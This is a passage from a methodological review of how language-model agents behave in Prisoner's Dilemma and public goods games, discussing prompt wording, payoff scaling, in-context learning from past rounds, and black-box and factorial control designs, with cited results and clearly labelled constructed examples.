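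Moral language affects some models much more than others. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. The standard prompt named the game and called the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". A moralised prompt dropped the game's name and offered a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. Another prompt described the choice in terms of risk. The table gives the change in cooperation from the standard prompt, in percentage points.

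| Model | Moralised prompt | Risk prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3 | +4.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 | +3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 | −7.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +2.2 | −6.7 |

Neither change for Gemini was statistically significant. All three prompts told the agent to maximise its points, and its persona told it to look for patterns to exploit, so the moral wording conflicted with an explicit selfish goal. The wording might have a larger effect without that goal.

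The risk prompt also misdescribes the game by calling cooperation "safer" and defection "riskier". Under the stated payoffs, a defector always earns at least 1 point, while a cooperator may earn nothing. A model that defects less after reading the prompt may simply be acting on this false description.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) set no goal and used much stronger moral contexts. It tested nine models in a two-player public goods game and a Prisoner's Dilemma. In one context, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, competing companies decide whether to protect users' privacy, and in the third, they decide whether to make a cleaning product less harmful to the environment. Every model cooperated more in the moral contexts than in the neutral version, averaged over both games. Cooperation rose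 from 20.1% to 68.1% for GPT-4o, from 34.0% to 55.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 0% to 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B.

These increases came from settings that changed more than the wording. A contract gives the agent a promise to keep, while the privacy and environmental stories add people outside the game whom its choice could harm. An agent that contributes more in these settings may be responding to the promise or to the people it could harm. To study moral language alone, an experimenter would have to keep the parties, promises and consequences the same in both versions.

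The relationship between the players can also matter. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that cooperation is about 31 percentage points higher when a prompt describes sharing between friends than when it describes business. The estimate covers three models and four games, but it uses reconstructed published rates rather than new runs.

Changing a game's story sometimes has little effect on how models play. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their public goods game as a "community project initiative" in which community members make investments. Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated at a high rate, and o1-mini contributed somewhat more than before but still far less than Llama. The researchers conclude that strategic calculation matters more than phrasing for these models. One alternative wording is not much evidence for that, especially since it raised o1-mini's contributions.

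### Payoff scale and language

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes only the units, so it should not affect the choices of a player who cares only about those payoffs. This gives framing experiments an unusually clear prediction to test. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with five models, five languages and ten payoff scales, from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original payoffs. The main analysis covers 10,000 of the 12,000 pairs of agents in the published data.

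The prompt described a criminal interrogation in which players try to minimise their penalties. It also labelled each agent either cooperative or selfish. The persona effect below is the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points.

| Model | Range of cooperation over the ten scales | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
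|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% to 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% to 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% to 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% to 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% to 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Every model's cooperation rate changed with the scale, but the direction differed between models, so averaging the five hides much of the effect. The pooled rate varied by only 15.4 points, and the rates of three individual models varied by more than that.

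With the smallest penalties, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. Han and colleagues do not claim to know why, but mistaking the penalties for rewards would produce this pattern. If both players choose option A, each receives a penalty of 6. If both choose B, each receives 2. If they choose differently, the player who chose A receives 0 and the other receives 10. Option B is therefore the cooperative choice. But an agent that reads the penalties as rewards will think B is better for itself, since B gives it 10 instead of 6 if the other player chooses A, and 2 instead of 0 if the other chooses B. A selfish agent that makes this mistake will choose B, and the program will count it as a cooperator.

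*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* reports signs of the same mistake by Claude 3.5 Haiku when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the payoffs were a tenth of their usual size. The Arabic and Chinese prompts in Han and colleagues' experiment encourage the mistake, because they list penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues therefore do not attribute differences between the languages to language alone. Their checks confirmed that the program scored the games correctly but did not establish that the models understood them. Misreading may not explain the whole pattern, but an experimenter can reduce the risk of it by stating payoffs as gains and asking comprehension questions at every payoff scale.

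Rescaling a public goods game can change how many options the agent has. If the endowment rises from 20 coins to 2,000 and the agent can still contribute any whole number of coins, it has 2,001 options instead of 21. Restricting contributions to multiples of 100 keeps the number of options at 21.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* also compared languages in a public goods game. Three copies of a model played ten rounds, each choosing to contribute or keep 10 units per round. The multiplier was 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, so *m* was about 0.37, 0.67 or 0.97. Cooperation began at roughly 40 to 60% and then fell faster in Vietnamese than in English. With a cooperative persona, GPT-4o contributed far more in English, while Mistral Large contributed almost equally in both languages. The curves average only six to ten runs per model, and the experiment used one prompt template per language.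 A different Vietnamese translation might have given a different result, so experimenters studying language should use several translations of each prompt.

### What a cooperative label might change

Suppose a model contributes 14 coins in a "Teamwork Game" and 6 in a "Taxation Game". The name may have changed how much the model values the other players' earnings, what it expects them to contribute, or what it thinks the experimenter wants. Only a change in how it values their earnings would make the extra 8 coins prosocial.

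If the model is a conditional cooperator, wording can affect how much it contributes by changing what it expects from others. It may well have learned from human conversation to expect more from a team than from taxpayers.

Sreedhar and colleagues recorded contributions but not beliefs. In a five-round version of their experiment, average contributions fell from 75% to 55% under "Teamwork" and rose from 30% to 45% under "Taxation". If the names worked by changing expectations, their effect should fade like this as players learn how the game is going. But each group included players who saw different names, so their contributions could have converged for other reasons through shared experience. The name also became a smaller part of the model's input as the game went on.

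In Backmann and colleagues' main experiment, the opponent either always cooperated or always defected, and the agents saw its choice after each round. After a few rounds, different expectations about the opponent are therefore unlikely to explain all of the extra cooperation in the moral contexts, although an agent could still cooperate to try to change its opponent's behaviour.

Other players' reactions can also enlarge a framing effect. Moralised wording changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points when two copies played each other, but by an average of 11.7 points against four fixed strategies. When two copies play, a small initial increase in one's cooperation can lead the other to cooperate more, which enlarges the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with a change of 0.8 points against a copy and an average of 5.8 against the fixed strategies. The averages for fixed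 strategies ignore the direction of each change.

Models also respond to hints that have nothing to do with other people's welfare. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) filled in a choice in advance and told seven models that they could change it. In one of their two games, four players each take up to 30 units from a shared resource. The suggested amounts included 26, which no standard account of the game recommends. On average, each suggestion made models more likely to choose that exact amount.

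The same model could follow a suggested default under one wording and almost ignore it under another. "Select whatever number you prefer" weakened the default's effect in both the resource game and a public goods game where contributions had to reach a threshold. "The system suggests" strengthened it only in the resource game. A model that treats an arbitrary number as advice may respond to the word "Teamwork" in the same way.

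### Telling these explanations apart

The easiest check is to ask the model for its predictions. In a separate copy of the prompt, the experimenter can ask how many coins each of the other players will contribute, and in another copy, how many the experimenter hopes the model will contribute. If the answers are the same under both names, expectations are unlikely to explain the difference in contributions. If the answers are higher under the "Teamwork" name, expectations might explain it, but the name could also have raised the model's predictions and its contribution separately.

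The game's name may change what the model expects the other players to contribute, so the experimenter should also fix their contributions. For example, the experimenter can state in the prompt that the other three players have already committed a total of 30 coins. If the model believes this, the name can no longer affect its expectations. Asking for a contribution at several totals, such as 0, 30 and 60, would also show whether the name changes how strongly the model responds to what the others contribute.

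Finally, the experimenter can use the same names in a game where contributions don't benefit anyone else. The version in which partners receive a fixed payment works best, because "Teamwork" would sound odd as the name of a solo account. Here is a constructed example, in coins out of 20.

| Condition | "Teamwork" | "Taxation" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open game | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Others' contributions fixed at 30 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
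| Fixed contributions, and partners receive a fixed payment | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Fixing the others' contributions reduces the difference by 3 coins, which probably reflects expectations about what the others will contribute. Removing the benefit to the partners reduces it by another 2, which concern for others might explain. The last 3 remain even though nobody gains, so they more likely come from habit or from the model responding to what the experimenter seems to want.

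This division is only approximate. The name "Teamwork" makes little sense when partners cannot gain, so a model might ignore it there. The model might also assume that the experimenter wants it to be generous only where generosity helps somebody. Pre-filling a contribution of 15 coins in both the open game and the control would be a further check. If the model follows the pre-filled amount more closely in the open game, it responds to hints differently in the two settings, and the 2 coins are weaker evidence of concern for others.

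### Using several paraphrases

A comparison based on one prompt can be badly misleading. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 nearly the same persona as a paragraph and as a bulleted list. When two copies of the model played each other, they cooperated in 98.2% of decisions with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. Switching from the paragraph to the list lowered DeepSeek V3.2's cooperation by only 1.3 percentage points.

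Backmann and colleagues found much more stability when they tested three paraphrases of two of their prompts on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Cooperation differed from the original by an average of 1.8 points, with a standard deviation of 2.4. This is evidence that those prompts are stable on those models, but it doesn't show that a new prompt will be equally stable. When Long and Teplica reworded their instructions for a second experiment, for instance, the effect of naming the partner shrank or reversed.

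An experimenter can build this variation into the design:

1. Write about ten versions of the whole prompt before collecting data. Vary the vocabulary, the order of the sentences and the layout.
2. Check that each version gives the same payoffs, and ask the model comprehension questions about every version.
3. Use each version both with and without beneficiaries. Change only the sentences that say what happens to the partners' returns.
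4. If the game's name or moral language is of interest, use each name in both conditions too.
5. Report the difference between the conditions for every version, along with the average, the range and the number of versions in which the difference reverses.

Every version appears in both conditions, so a phrase that encourages contributions in general raises them in both, and its effect largely cancels out when the conditions are compared. If a phrase raises contributions only when others benefit, the effect will be visible in the results for individual versions.

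More calls to the model cannot replace more versions. Suppose the difference between conditions varies across versions with standard deviation *τ*, and individual replies to one version vary with standard deviation *σ*. With *K* versions and *R* independent calls per version in each condition, the average difference has a standard error of

√((*τ*² + 2*σ*²/*R*) / *K*)

If *τ* is 3 coins and *σ* is 6, an experimenter can spend 1,000 calls per condition in several ways.

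| Versions | Calls per version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.01 coins |
| 10 | 100 | 0.99 coins |
| 50 | 20 | 0.50 coins |

An experimenter who tests just one wording cannot estimate *τ* and would report a standard error of only 0.27 coins. The result would look very precise, even though another wording could easily give a different answer.

### Whether any wording is neutral

Every prompt influences the model in some way, and averaging results over ten prompts does not produce a neutral one. An experimenter therefore cannot claim to have found how much a model contributes when nothing influences it.

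A control only requires the same wording in both conditions. Suppose a model contributes between 4 and 15 coins depending on the wording, but always contributes about 3 coins more when others benefit. The wording then heavily affects how much the model contributes overall, but not how much more it contributes when others benefit. If that difference instead ranged from −4 to 10 coins across wordings, the experimenter would have to report that the model's response to others benefiting depends on how the prompt describes the game.

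Wording can also hide a response. A prompt that tells the agent to maximise its own points may produce zero contributions in both conditions, and one that urges generosity may produce full contributions in both. A pilot run of the open game can identify such prompts. The experimenter should drop them before running the control, so that the size of the difference between conditions cannot influence which prompts are kept.

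In an earlier position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye and colleagues answer a related objection, that all empirical methods are sensitive to arbitrary choices. They agree, but point out that other fields have procedures for measuring that sensitivity, such as repeating an analysis under every reasonable set of assumptions. They also consider testing two prompt variants weaker evidence than testing a wider range.

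Even a wide range of wordings includes only those the experimenter thought of. Ten paraphrases by one person may share an assumption, for example that the other players are people. A shared slant would be less likely if several people wrote the paraphrases independently, without knowing which result the experimenter expects.

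## Separating learning from payoffs across rounds

Wording can affect contributions in any round, whereas payoff-based learning can only explain how they change after the first. A black box can control for this learning only if the agent learns. People facing the box do, but many language models contribute the same amount every round, and some contribute more as the game goes on.

### Three kinds of learning

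Researchers use "learning" for three processes in a language model. Before the experiment, a developer adjusts the model's weights, partly by rewarding replies that people or programs rate highly. During the experiment, a researcher could adjust the weights again after each round. Within a single game, the model may learn in context from the record in its prompt.

Experimenters can control for in-context learning within the experiment because they decide what the record contains. They can also control for weight updates during the experiment by training two copies of the model with the same starting weights, one on the open game and the other on the black box. This is rarely necessary, since ordinary chatbot experiments don't change the weights.

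Training before the experiment affects both conditions. If a model contributes 5 coins more when others benefit, no control can show whether it does so because its developer rewarded generous answers or because it learned the habit from human writing. To study that, an experimenter has to compare versions of the model from different stages of training.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for seven families of small open-weight models. Each family had a base version trained only to predict text, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds. In the public goods game, with 40 past rounds visible, base models contributed in about 60% of decisions when *m* was 0.8 and 57% when it was 0.4. The fully trained versions contributed in 42% and 31%. Training after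 the base stage therefore made the models less cooperative in long games and more responsive to how much they lost by contributing. The base models' rates may partly reflect near-random choice between two options.

Teo found that instruction-tuned models contribute more than base models in the opening round of a public goods game. This seems to support the opposite conclusion, but a model can start with high contributions and still reduce them over 200 rounds.

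Earlier training can also change how a model learns in context. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models on tasks where an agent must find which of several options gives the highest reward. The models improved, mostly because they got better at exploiting what they had already found. A model with such training might settle on an input to the black box sooner than one without it, even if both cared equally about other players.

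### What models learn from rewards in the record

The black box resembles a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and has to learn from the results which option is best. In the box, each number of coins from 0 to 20 is an option.

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had versions of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets for 100 rounds, with 200 runs per condition. The prompt asked the model to find as many gold coins as possible and listed its earlier results. When Planet X paid out 75% of the time and Planet Y 25%, the models chose X in 95 to 98% of rounds at the least random sampling setting. When both planets paid out 25% of the time, the models still chose one planet at least 80 times in 90 to 97% of runs.

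The high score with unequal planets is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because the models almost always visited X first, whatever the payoffs, and X was also the better planet. A model that repeated its first choice regardless of the results would have scored at least as well. Wang, Ward and Zhang also required single-character answers, so the models could not write out any reasoning first.

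In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to find out which of two peers was better at a task. They usually committed to one peer, often the worse one, within the first few rounds and never reconsidered. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) cites earlier research that attributes poor exploration to models' biases toward repeating the most frequent action in the record and toward taking the best option so far without trying others.

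Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether the rewards in a record of past attempts affect how much models improve. They had models attempt the same programming or text-based science task many times, with earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt. Then they reversed the scores, replaced them with random ones, or removed them. Qwen-3.5-9B improved by almost the same amount in every case. In another test, with six models and a fixed set of earlier attempts, true scores helped more than both random and reversed scores in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and task.

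The models mostly seemed to imitate the earlier attempts. When Kwon and colleagues showed Qwen-3.5-9B ten attempts without scores, the share of its new programs that matched one of them rose from 16.3% to 34.3%. With the true scores added, the share was 30.5%, and labelling every attempt a failure lowered it only to about 27%.

This doesn't show that models would ignore their payoffs in a black box. A programming task describes what a correct program should do, so a model can improve without looking at its scores. A black box gives no such description, so a model can only learn which input is best from its payoffs. Kwon and colleagues also tested only small and mid-range models. But the imitation they found is still a problem for a black-box experiment. An agent whose record shows that it put in 10 coins in each of five rounds may put in 10 again whatever it earned, and this would look like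 a settled preference.

Models may also follow a trend in past rounds without working out the effects of their own choices. In Liu, Li and colleagues' *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026), 50 agents decided in each round whether to join a public project at an announced cost. The more agents joined, the more each participant earned. The best decision depended only on the current cost, so the order of the costs should not have mattered. When earnings depended heavily on how many others joined and costs rose steadily, showing GPT-5 agents three past rounds cut the typical error in total participation from 11.1 agents to 5.6. When costs alternated between high and low, the error fell only from 18.7 to 14.2. The researchers conclude that the agents were extrapolating trends.

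Their other results are less clear. In a second irregular order, with less at stake in what others did, the same history cut the error from 17.2 to 3.3. But in that lower-stakes setting, the error without any visible history also ranged from 6.2 to 17.2 depending on the order of costs, even though the agents could not have known that order. The comparison is still a useful warning about black-box games. If the hidden co-players put in less each round, an agent may lower its own input because the numbers in its record are falling, without having learned that its own coins lose money.

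### Changing what the agent sees

An experimenter can test what an agent responds to by changing its record. The table gives predictions for a pure payoff-based learner and a pure conditional cooperator in the open game.

| Change to the record | Payoff-based learner | Conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the agent's own earnings | Stops adjusting, unless it calculates them | Carries on as before |
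| Hide the others' contributions | Carries on as before | Stops adjusting, unless it calculates their total |
| Clear the record | Returns to its first-round contribution | Returns to its first-round contribution |
| Shuffle the order of the rounds | No change if it uses the whole record | Changes if it responds mainly to the latest round |
| Replace the record with one in which others gave more | Depends on which of its own contributions earned most | Contributes more |

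Hiding information works less well with models than the first two rows suggest, because an agent that knows the rule can often work out what is hidden. Suppose an agent in the four-player game with *m* = 0.4 contributes 10 coins and earns 26. It can calculate that the others contributed a total of (26 − 20 + 0.6 × 10) / 0.4 = 30 coins, so hiding their contributions conceals only how much each of them gave. An agent that sees the contributions can also calculate its own earnings.

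Adding information can still be revealing. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) compares records of an agent's own actions with records of everyone's actions in a routing game. According to the paper, standard algorithms for learning in games use other players' actions only through the payoffs they produce. So if an agent already sees its earnings and changes its behaviour when it is also shown the others' contributions, it is not learning from payoffs alone. If it already sees the others' contributions and its own contributions decline faster when earnings are added, that would suggest payoff-based learning, as it did with people. But the earnings line might also remind a model to make money.

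Clearing the record tests whether it affects the agent's contributions. Suppose an agent contributes 12 coins in round 1 and 4 in round 9. If a copy with an empty record contributes 12 in round 10, something in the record lowered the original agent's contributions. If the copy contributes 4, it is probably responding to the round number. Neither result distinguishes the two kinds of agent, so the experimenter would next restore only the earnings or only the others' contributions to the record.

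Shuffling whole rounds mainly distinguishes agents that use the entire record from those that react to its last line. A payoff-based learner that compares only its last two rounds would also change its behaviour after a shuffle, so such a change does not prove conditional cooperation.

Shuffling the black box's payouts among rounds does not break the link between the agent's inputs and its earnings. The agent still gives up every coin it puts in, and if payouts no longer rise with inputs, the payoff slope steepens from −0.6 to about −1. For the agent to learn nothing from its earnings about how much to put in, the box has to return every coin in full and add a random amount, so that all inputs earn the same on average.

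Replacing the record of past rounds gives the experimenter the most control, but a careless replacement changes several possible causes of cooperation at once. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play a trust game with 80 past rounds in the prompt, then replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. All five models they tested cooperated substantially more. Since the number of rounds was the same, the content of the record must have caused the change. But the invented rounds showed cooperative partners, a cooperative agent and high payoffs, so a conditional cooperator, an agent that copies its own past and a payoff-based learner would all have cooperated more.

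A better pair of records keeps the others' contributions identical and changes only which of the agent's own contributions each one shares a round with. Here is a constructed example with four players, 20 coins and *m* = 0.4.

| Round | Others' total | Own contribution, record A | Earnings, record A | Own contribution, record B | Earnings, record B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 4 | 23.6 | 16 | 16.4 |
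| 2 | 45 | 16 | 28.4 | 4 | 35.6 |
| 3 | 15 | 4 | 23.6 | 16 | 16.4 |
| 4 | 45 | 16 | 28.4 | 4 | 35.6 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 | 26.0 | 10 | 26.0 |

In both records the agent contributes an average of 10 coins and earns an average of 26, and the last round is the same. In record A it earns 4.8 coins more when it contributes 16 than when it contributes 4, while in record B it earns 19.2 coins less. A payoff-based learner should therefore contribute more after record A than after record B. A conditional cooperator should contribute the same amount after either record, because it sees the same behaviour from its groupmates in both.

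An agent that copies the recent choices shown for its own position might also contribute more after record A, where the round 4 contribution was 16 coins, than after record B, where it was 4. To remove this effect, the experimenter can run both records again with rounds 1 to 4 in reverse order and average the results from both orders. The prompt should say that someone else made the earlier decisions.

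The experimenter can use the same two records in the black box by leaving out the others' totals. The difference between the model's contributions after A and after B then shows how strongly it learns from payoffs when it has no other information. In the open game, an agent that understands the rule doesn't need this evidence, because it already knows that it loses 0.6 on each coin it contributes. If it still contributes more after record A, it is learning from payoffs even though it could have calculated the answer.

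### Whether models adapt at all

Bin Tareaf used ten-round public goods games in which people's contributions typically fall from about 50% of their endowment to 15%. Of the eleven models with complete data, seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three stayed level, and one, Qwen3-32B, fell from 15% to zero. Gemma 2 rose from 50% to 99% and Llama 3.1 from 55% to 97%.

Payoff-based learning could have produced the rising curves, even though they may seem to show the opposite. Each group consisted of copies of one model, and when copies raise their contributions together, each one earns more. Agents that try to match or slightly exceed their groupmates' contributions would also produce these curves.

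Bin Tareaf also ran two simple simulated players through the same game. The contributions of a conditional cooperator fell from 48% to 7%. Those of a learner that repeats choices in proportion to what those choices have earned fell by only 3 percentage points. This learner learns more slowly than people do, and other settings might have sped it up. But over ten rounds, an agent that does learn from payoffs can look almost the same as one that learns nothing.

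Teo tested 360 combinations of model size, sampling temperature and other settings in the Qwen 2.5 family. People's contributions in the matching experiment fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose on average at every size, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens per round, and the steepest decline in any combination was 0.63. In a separate test, Teo told models the others' average contribution and asked how much they would contribute. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in that average, about the same as human conditional cooperators. The 1.5-billion-parameter model contributed only 0.12 to 0.23 tokens more.

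Contributions can stay flat across rounds even when agents revise their beliefs, so a flat curve doesn't establish Teo's conclusion that the larger model has a rule for responding to others but doesn't revise its beliefs during the game. Suppose each of four agents contributes 5 coins plus 0.6 times the average of its groupmates' last contributions. If all four start at 12.5 coins, they will contribute 12.5 in every later round, even if they revise their beliefs perfectly. Conditional cooperation leads to a decline only if agents give less than they see others give, and a group made up of copies of one model may have no agent that starts the decline.

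*Cooperation Without Adaptation* separates the effect of partners from the effect of payoffs more directly. Huynh and colleagues placed each model in a group with five scripted partners and varied the risk that everyone would lose their savings if the group missed its target. For four of the five models, the type of partner explained 69 to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half of the variation for a player that always made the most profitable choice.

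Some models kept contributing after the group had reached its target and the outcome was settled. When all five partners contributed the maximum, Grok 4.20 contributed 16.2 of its 40 units after that point, and Qwen3-235B contributed 8.1. The other three models contributed between 0 and 1.1. The prompt did not show the running total, so some of these contributions may be due to arithmetic errors.

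These results show that the models barely used the stated payoffs, but do not test payoff-based learning, because the possible loss came only at the end of the game and the agents never saw whether it happened. The results also depended on the models not being given a goal. When Huynh and colleagues told them that only their own final payoff counted, Claude Haiku 4.5's contributions at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 20.0 to 1.4. Grok 4.20's barely changed. Claude and Gemini could evidently work out that contributing was pointless at zero risk, but the original instructions had not told them to maximize their own payoff.

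Results look different in longer games. *The Memory Curse* covers games of up to 500 rounds and varies how many past rounds the agents can see. The table shows how often agents contributed in the paper's three-player public goods game, as a percentage of decisions.

| Model | No history | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.2 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 53.0 |
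| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.2 | 43.5 | 20.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 3.8 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.6 | 74.9 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11.2 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 97.9 |

All of these models respond to their records, even the two that contribute almost every time once they can see any history. In five of the seven, the contribution rate is at least 20 percentage points lower with 80 rounds visible than with two. The effect also appears within a single group. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent that saw two rounds played with two that saw 80, its contribution rate was 33 percentage points higher than theirs.

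A longer record contains more evidence that contributing loses money and more examples of other players defecting, so either payoff-based learning or conditional cooperation could explain the drop. Liu and colleagues favour an explanation based on trust. As the record grew, the models' written reasoning contained fewer words about cooperation, though hardly more about betrayal. This is weak evidence for the trust explanation, because a model responding only to its losses would also write less about cooperating.

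The clearest sign of adaptation without a stated payoff rule comes from a simulated fishery in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Agents weren't told how their effort affected their catch or the stock of fish. When fish reproduced quickly, DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its effort for 15 to 20 rounds, then cautiously raised it, and its groups often survived to the 50-round limit. GPT-4o left its effort almost unchanged, and groups of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 agents lasted about 30 rounds.

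These agents also saw how their peers were doing and voted on a shared rule. When Gupta and colleagues removed both, leaving each agent with only its own history and feedback from the environment, groups lasted 16.2 rounds on average, the shortest of any version. This condition is the closest to a black box, but an early collapse does not necessarily mean the agents failed to learn from payoffs, because agents that learn to catch more fish because it raises their payoffs would also empty the lake.

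Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from the length of the games, since a ten-round game can't show how 80 visible rounds affect an agent. The studies also used different models. Teo used a single family of older models, and Bin Tareaf used small open-weight models and turned off deliberate reasoning in those that offered it. The models that changed most in the longer experiments, DeepSeek-R1 and the two GPT-OSS models, are all trained to reason before answering.

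The prompts also gave the agents different reasons to contribute. *The Memory Curse* told agents to aim for the highest long-run total and that there was a 99% chance of another round. Contributing can be profitable under those instructions, so Llama-3.3-70B's steady 100% may be a sensible strategy. Huynh and colleagues' standard prompt named no personal goal, so a steady contribution there looks more like a habit.

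### What a flat curve leaves open

If an agent never learns that putting coins into the box loses money, its inputs reveal only what it does when it doesn't know.

Suppose that in every round a model contributes 14 coins in the open game and puts 8 into the box. The model may have a habit of giving 14 in games it recognises and answering 8 when a prompt tells it little, so the 6-coin gap is not evidence of concern for others. If it puts 14 into the box as well, it learned nothing in either condition, so the equal curves don't show that it was learning from payoffs in the open game. They also don't show that it is a steady altruist, since nobody gains from the box.

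Inputs to the box may also stay flat across rounds because the agent cannot learn from the payoffs, has not tried any other input, or has no reason to earn more coins.

### A box that pays

An experimenter can test whether a model can learn by giving it a second box in which putting coins in is profitable. The *m* = 1.6 box from the experiments with people is a poor choice because raising *m* also magnifies the effect of the co-players' inputs. With four players who choose independently, an agent would need about 87 rounds to detect the slope when *m* is 1.6, compared with about 7 when *m* is 0.4.

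It is better to change only the return on the agent's own coins and leave the hidden co-players' part alone. With *x* for the agent's input and *S* for the co-players' total, the two boxes give

losing box: earnings = 20 − 0.6*x* + 0.4*S*

paying box: earnings = 20 + 0.6*x* + 0.4*S*

The slopes are equally steep in opposite directions, and the noise is identical if both boxes use the same recorded co-players. Both boxes can also use the same prompt, word for word, because it leaves out the return on the agent's own coins. The agent can learn which box it has only from its payoffs.

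The experimenter needs both boxes because a model that always puts in 20 coins would seem to have mastered the paying box, just as models that always started with Planet X seemed to have found the better planet. The useful measure is the difference between the number of coins put into each box in the last few rounds. These numbers are made up.

| Agent | Losing box | Paying box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
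| Learns from its payoffs | 2 | 18 | 16 |
| Always puts in everything | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Always puts in half | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Settles early on whatever seemed to work | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The average of 12 coins in the last row might come from agents that all put in 12, or from 60% putting in 20 and 40% putting in nothing. Since models often commit to one option early, the experimenter should look at each game separately. If many agents settled on the wrong extreme, assigning them a few contributions of different sizes at the start would give them the evidence they failed to collect.

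After the last round, the experimenter can ask the agent how many coins it is best to put in. An agent that says 20 for the paying box but keeps putting in 10 has learned the payoffs without acting on them. Huynh and colleagues found a similar gap in several models, which ranked two strategies correctly when asked but hardly changed their contributions.

If an agent fails, the experimenter should give it both boxes again with an added instruction to earn as many coins as possible. If it now puts 18 coins into the box where that pays and 2 into the one where it doesn't, it could learn all along but had no reason to. Its inputs without the instruction therefore don't show how a self-interested agent behaves. The experimenter can't fix this by adding the instruction to the open game, because an agent told to maximise its own coins has in effect been told not to help anyone.

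If the agent still fails, a longer game or more room to reason may help, as long as the open game gets the same change. A model that still puts about 10 coins into both boxes after these changes is unsuitable for a black-box comparison. A better test for it is a single-round game with known rules in which the experimenter removes only the benefit to others.

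## Combining the controls and analysing the results

An agent that can learn to tell a losing box from a profitable one is suitable for an experiment that combines all the controls. Wording may change how strongly an agent responds to other players' gains. Separate experiments would miss this, but a factorial design can detect it because it tests every combination of the factors.

### Nine conditions

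The design has three factors with two levels each.

| Factor | One level | Other level |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | Present: partners keep their shares of the pool | Absent: partners receive a fixed payment |
| Wording | Neutral | Cooperative, for example "Teamwork Game" |
| Earnings | Withheld: the record lists only the agent's own contributions | Shown: the record also lists what the agent earned |

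Combining these controls gives eight conditions, and the prompt states the payoff rule in all of them. The ninth condition is a black box with neutral wording and earnings shown. The co-players' contributions come from recordings in every condition, so the same choice in the same round always earns the agent the same amount.

Each run produces one result, the agent's average contribution in the last four of 16 rounds, as a percentage of its endowment. First-round contributions provide a check. No agent has seen any earnings by then, so contributions should be about the same whether or not the experimenter plans to show earnings later, and learning cannot explain any difference.

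The experimenter should interleave runs of the different conditions in random order. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that providers sometimes update a model without announcing it. If the open game ran in March and the control in April, the experimenter could mistake the effect of an update between them for an effect of the control.

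### A worked example

These numbers are constructed. They show the average contributions of one model, in percent of its endowment.

| Wording | Earnings | Beneficiaries present | Beneficiaries absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Withheld | 42 | 30 | 12 |
| Neutral | Shown | 34 | 24 | 10 |
| Cooperative | Withheld | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Cooperative | Shown | 60 | 47 | 13 |
| Black box | Shown | – | 25 | – |

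An effect is the difference between two conditions that differ in only one factor. The eight open conditions give four such differences for each factor, and the factor's average effect is the mean of those four.

beneficiaries (present minus absent): (12 + 10 + 15 + 13) / 4 = 12.5 points

wording (cooperative minus neutral): (28 + 26 + 25 + 23) / 4 = 25.5 points

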